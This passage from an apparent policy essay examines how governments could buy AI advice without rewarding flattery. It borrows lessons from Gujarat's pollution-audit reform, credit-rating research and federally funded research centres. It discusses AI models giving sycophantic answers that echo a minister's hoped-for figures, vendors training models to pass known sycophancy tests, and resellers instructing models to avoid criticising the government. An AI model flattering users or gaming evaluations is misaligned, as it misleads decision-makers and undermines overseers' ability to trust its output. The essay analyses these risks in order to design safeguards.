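The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because each treated plant got the random assignment, the central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks together. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, and reported pollution at the treated plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the extra pay helped. But all the treated plants got it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would fail alone. A generous fixed fee does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and repeat checks may not deter an auditor whose leniency wins it more clients.

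The regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant.

### Where advice differs

Ratings and audits mainly serve third parties. An issuer benefits from an inflated rating while investors bear the risk, and a plant benefits from a false audit while its neighbours breathe the pollution. A minister who privately asks what her railway will cost is the person most likely to be misled by a flattering answer, so unlike the plant's owner, she has a reason to want the truth. Evidence from ratings and audits therefore probably overstates the pressure on AI companies to give flattering advice.

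The difference shrinks when she wants the estimate to persuade somebody else, such as the cabinet. A figure of 4 billion then works like a good credit rating, and the taxpayers bear the loss. She may have left office by the time the line opens.

Making readers pay doesn't always solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Some investors want risky bonds to have good ratings because regulations then let them hold those bonds with less capital in reserve. These investors pay for the ratings and read them, but can still prefer an inflated rating to an accurate one. A minister who needs a document to cite in parliament can likewise prefer favourable advice to accurate advice.

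An auditor also knew which plant was paying and what number its owner wanted, while an AI vendor seldom knows what the minister hopes to hear. But the AI's advice is harder to check than an audit, because the colleges could remeasure a plant's emissions within days and nobody can measure the cost of an unbuilt railway.

### A long contract at a flat fee

Prendergast's argument against incentive pay suggests that a ministry should buy AI advice on a long contract, at a flat fee that doesn't depend on how often staff use the model or how much they like it. A fee per question would reward the vendor for making the model popular.

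The flat fee probably does more good than the length of the contract. Five one-year contracts worth $40 million each put the same $200 million at stake as one five-year contract, so a vendor worried about renewal has as much to lose either way. The longer contract mainly gives the ministry more time to collect evidence. If the ministry asks for one short-term forecast a month, it will have about sixty results when the contract ends, though the railway will still be unfinished.

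A vendor with five years of guaranteed income has less reason to improve its model, so the ministry could end up with an outdated one. A long relationship can also make an evaluator more lenient. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to press the agency for a higher rating. Over five years, a minister's staff could similarly learn how to word requests to get the most helpful answers.

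Governments have tried flat fees for AI, though apparently to save money rather than to encourage candour. Under a US government agreement, each agency can get Grok for 42 cents, so xAI earns almost nothing from heavy use. But a company that charges so little presumably hopes to sell much more later, which makes renewal more important to it. No one seems to have studied whether the pricing affected Grok's advice.

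### Research centres with a government sponsor

The United States already buys some research and advice from federally funded research and development centres. Contractors run these centres, which depend on federal support and do work that neither the government nor ordinary companies can do as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) says that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. This should help the centre keep expert staff and get to know the agency's work.

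The procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets sponsors show a centre sensitive information that contractors don't normally see. In return, the Department of Defense expects its own centres to be objective, independent and free of conflicts of interest, according to its *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. Sponsoring agreements last up to five years, and a sponsor can renew one only after a review. SamSearch's *Sponsoring agreements* says they also limit how far a centre may compete with other firms.

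A centre could act as an intermediary between the minister and the vendor. Her office would send the centre the question about the railway. An analyst there would remove her figure of 4 billion, put the neutral version to one or more models, check the answers against the cost of comparable lines and sign the result. The vendor would not learn whose question it was, and the centre would have no product to sell her.

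But the centre would depend on its sponsor for much of its income, so it might fear displeasing the government far more than a large AI company does. Its analysts would also have careers to protect, so the original problem would return unless the minister had no influence over them or over the centre's review. The Congressional Research Service describes the benefits of these long relationships as "presumed", and those benefits may be easier to see in laboratory work than in policy advice.

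A centre also couldn't remove a model's sycophancy by removing the profit motive, since models from a non-profit institute are sycophantic too. It would have to design its questions and tests to account for this.

The arrangement is expensive and hard to expand. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that 41 centres received more than $31 billion in the 2024 financial year, though most of that presumably paid for research rather than advice, since their work ranges from nuclear weapons to cancer. The Defense Department caps the technical staff at its ten centres at 6,053, of whom 1,148 work in centres for studies and analysis, and each year its offices ask for far more than the cap allows. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report lists other concerns in Congress, including weak oversight, centres drifting beyond their original purpose, and contracts awarded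 without competition. None of these centres appears to have published evidence on whether AI advice becomes more candid when it passes through one.

### Paying for forecasts that turn out right

For questions with a clear outcome, a ministry can ask for a probability and score it later, which comes close to the kind of contract Ewerhart and Schmitz described. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

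Suppose that, based on the evidence, the railway's first station has a 30% chance of opening on time this year, but the minister has promised that it will. A model that forecasts 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for one that forecasts a flattering 80%. The honest 30% has the lowest average penalty of any forecast, so a vendor paid according to these scores would lose money by flattering her.

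In the second year, Gujarat's system tied auditors' fees to their accuracy without raising the average of 45,000 rupees per audit. The most accurate half got 52,500, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. A government could divide a fixed budget among its AI vendors in the same way.

Someone other than the vendor or the minister's office would have to choose the questions in advance, because the vendor could stick to easy ones and the office might leave out forecasts it expects to find embarrassing. Officials can also affect some outcomes, for instance by opening a station with half its platforms unfinished. A contract that ties the vendor's fee to certain forecasts could make it careful about those and no more candid about the rest.

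OLMo 3 showed a similar gap. Training it with rewards for checkable answers made it more likely to take the user's side on questions of opinion. No government seems to have reported paying an AI vendor based on the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Letting someone else choose and check

The reform in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from plants, and a government could do something similar for AI advice. A central body would approve several models, pay the vendors from a common fund and assign models to ministries at random. A minister could complain about her model but not cancel it, and a vendor would gain nothing by becoming known as agreeable.

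The body would also need to check the advice. It can repeat a random 20% of the ministry's important questions with the user's hints removed and compare the answers. The comparison takes minutes and works even for questions that nobody will be able to settle for twelve years, such as the true cost of the railway. If a model flatters the user in ten answers to important questions, there is about an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked.

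Under the old rules in Gujarat, an auditor could lose its licence for false reports, but hardly anybody looked for them, so the threat of a penalty wasn't enough. The White House memorandum M-26-04 lets agencies end a contract over untruthful answers. That might deter vendors just as little unless somebody regularly checks the answers.

The checkers need some independence from the business they check. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges couldn't audit the type of plant they were checking, so they weren't competing for the same work. A body that tests AI models shouldn't sell one or depend on the minister for its budget. Its leaders may have political preferences too, and if the president can dismiss them at will, a vendor could end up flattering them instead of the minister. Random assignment will also give some ministries a model that suits their work badly.

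These checks would miss any slant that is the same with and without the hint. A model that always underestimates the cost of railways would pass. So would a model that a reseller has instructed never to criticise the government, unless the checkers also asked the question without that instruction.

Governments have tried only parts of this. The General Services Administration negotiates AI deals that many agencies use, but it doesn't assign models to agencies at random. The Department of Energy's prompt pairs are meant to reveal political bias, not agreement with the user. Neither has published results showing whether officials now get less flattering answers.

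### Asking several vendors

Asking several vendors can help a ministry if it compares their answers fairly, but it can also let a minister pick the answer she wants. Suppose the railway's true cost is 10 billion, and five vendors each give an honest estimate with independent errors of typically about 1 billion. The lowest estimate will be about 8.8 billion on average. If she quotes only that one, she will understate the cost even though no vendor flattered her.

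Bond markets have partly dealt with this kind of shopping around. Moody's and S&P publish ratings for nearly all corporate bonds sold to the US public, even if the issuer refuses to pay for the rating, so a company can't hide an unwelcome one. In 2005, a widely used bond index began classifying bonds by the middle rating from three agencies. A ministry could follow both examples by keeping every vendor's answer on file and committing, before it asks, to put the middle one in the cabinet paper.

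Asking several models costs more, because the ministry has to pay for and secure each system. It also works only if the models don't share a slant, and every model that Conlon and Schwardmann compared favoured the user's leaning. The middle answer from five such models could still be too close to the minister's figure, so somebody should word the question to them neutrally.

The effect of competition also depends on who decides which vendors to keep. If the minister's office can drop any vendor that annoys it, five vendors may be worse than one, for the reason Becker and Milbourn suggest. A central body could instead give all the vendors a reason to be accurate by dropping whichever does worst on scored forecasts and repeated questions.

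### Fixed versions and tests for sycophancy

An update like the one to GPT-4o can make a ministry's earlier tests out of date within days. To guard against this, the ministry can contract for a version whose parameters the vendor may not change, and test any replacement before staff use it.

The test could consist of 400 questions, each asked once with a hint and once without. Suppose the current version follows the hint on 20% of them. Chance would typically move that result by about 2 percentage points, so a rise to 22% in the new version could easily be chance, but a rise to 30% would be a clear warning. The ministry should write its own questions and keep them secret, because a vendor that knew them could train the model to pass.

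Companies and governments have made more progress on testing than on the other measures. OpenAI has promised sycophancy tests and Anthropic has reported a slight improvement on its own, but neither company has shown how its models respond to a minister defending a railway project. The US defence department's tests of Claude are closer to what a ministry needs, but nothing in the court record indicates that they measure flattery.

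A fixed version also goes out of date. It may lack security updates and knowledge of recent events, and any sycophancy it started with will remain. The ministry would have to keep the system prompt fixed as well, since a reseller could otherwise make the model more agreeable without changing its parameters. The safest test uses the same software that officials use, with the reseller's instructions in place, and the ministry should repeat it without notice, as the colleges did at the plants in Gujarat.
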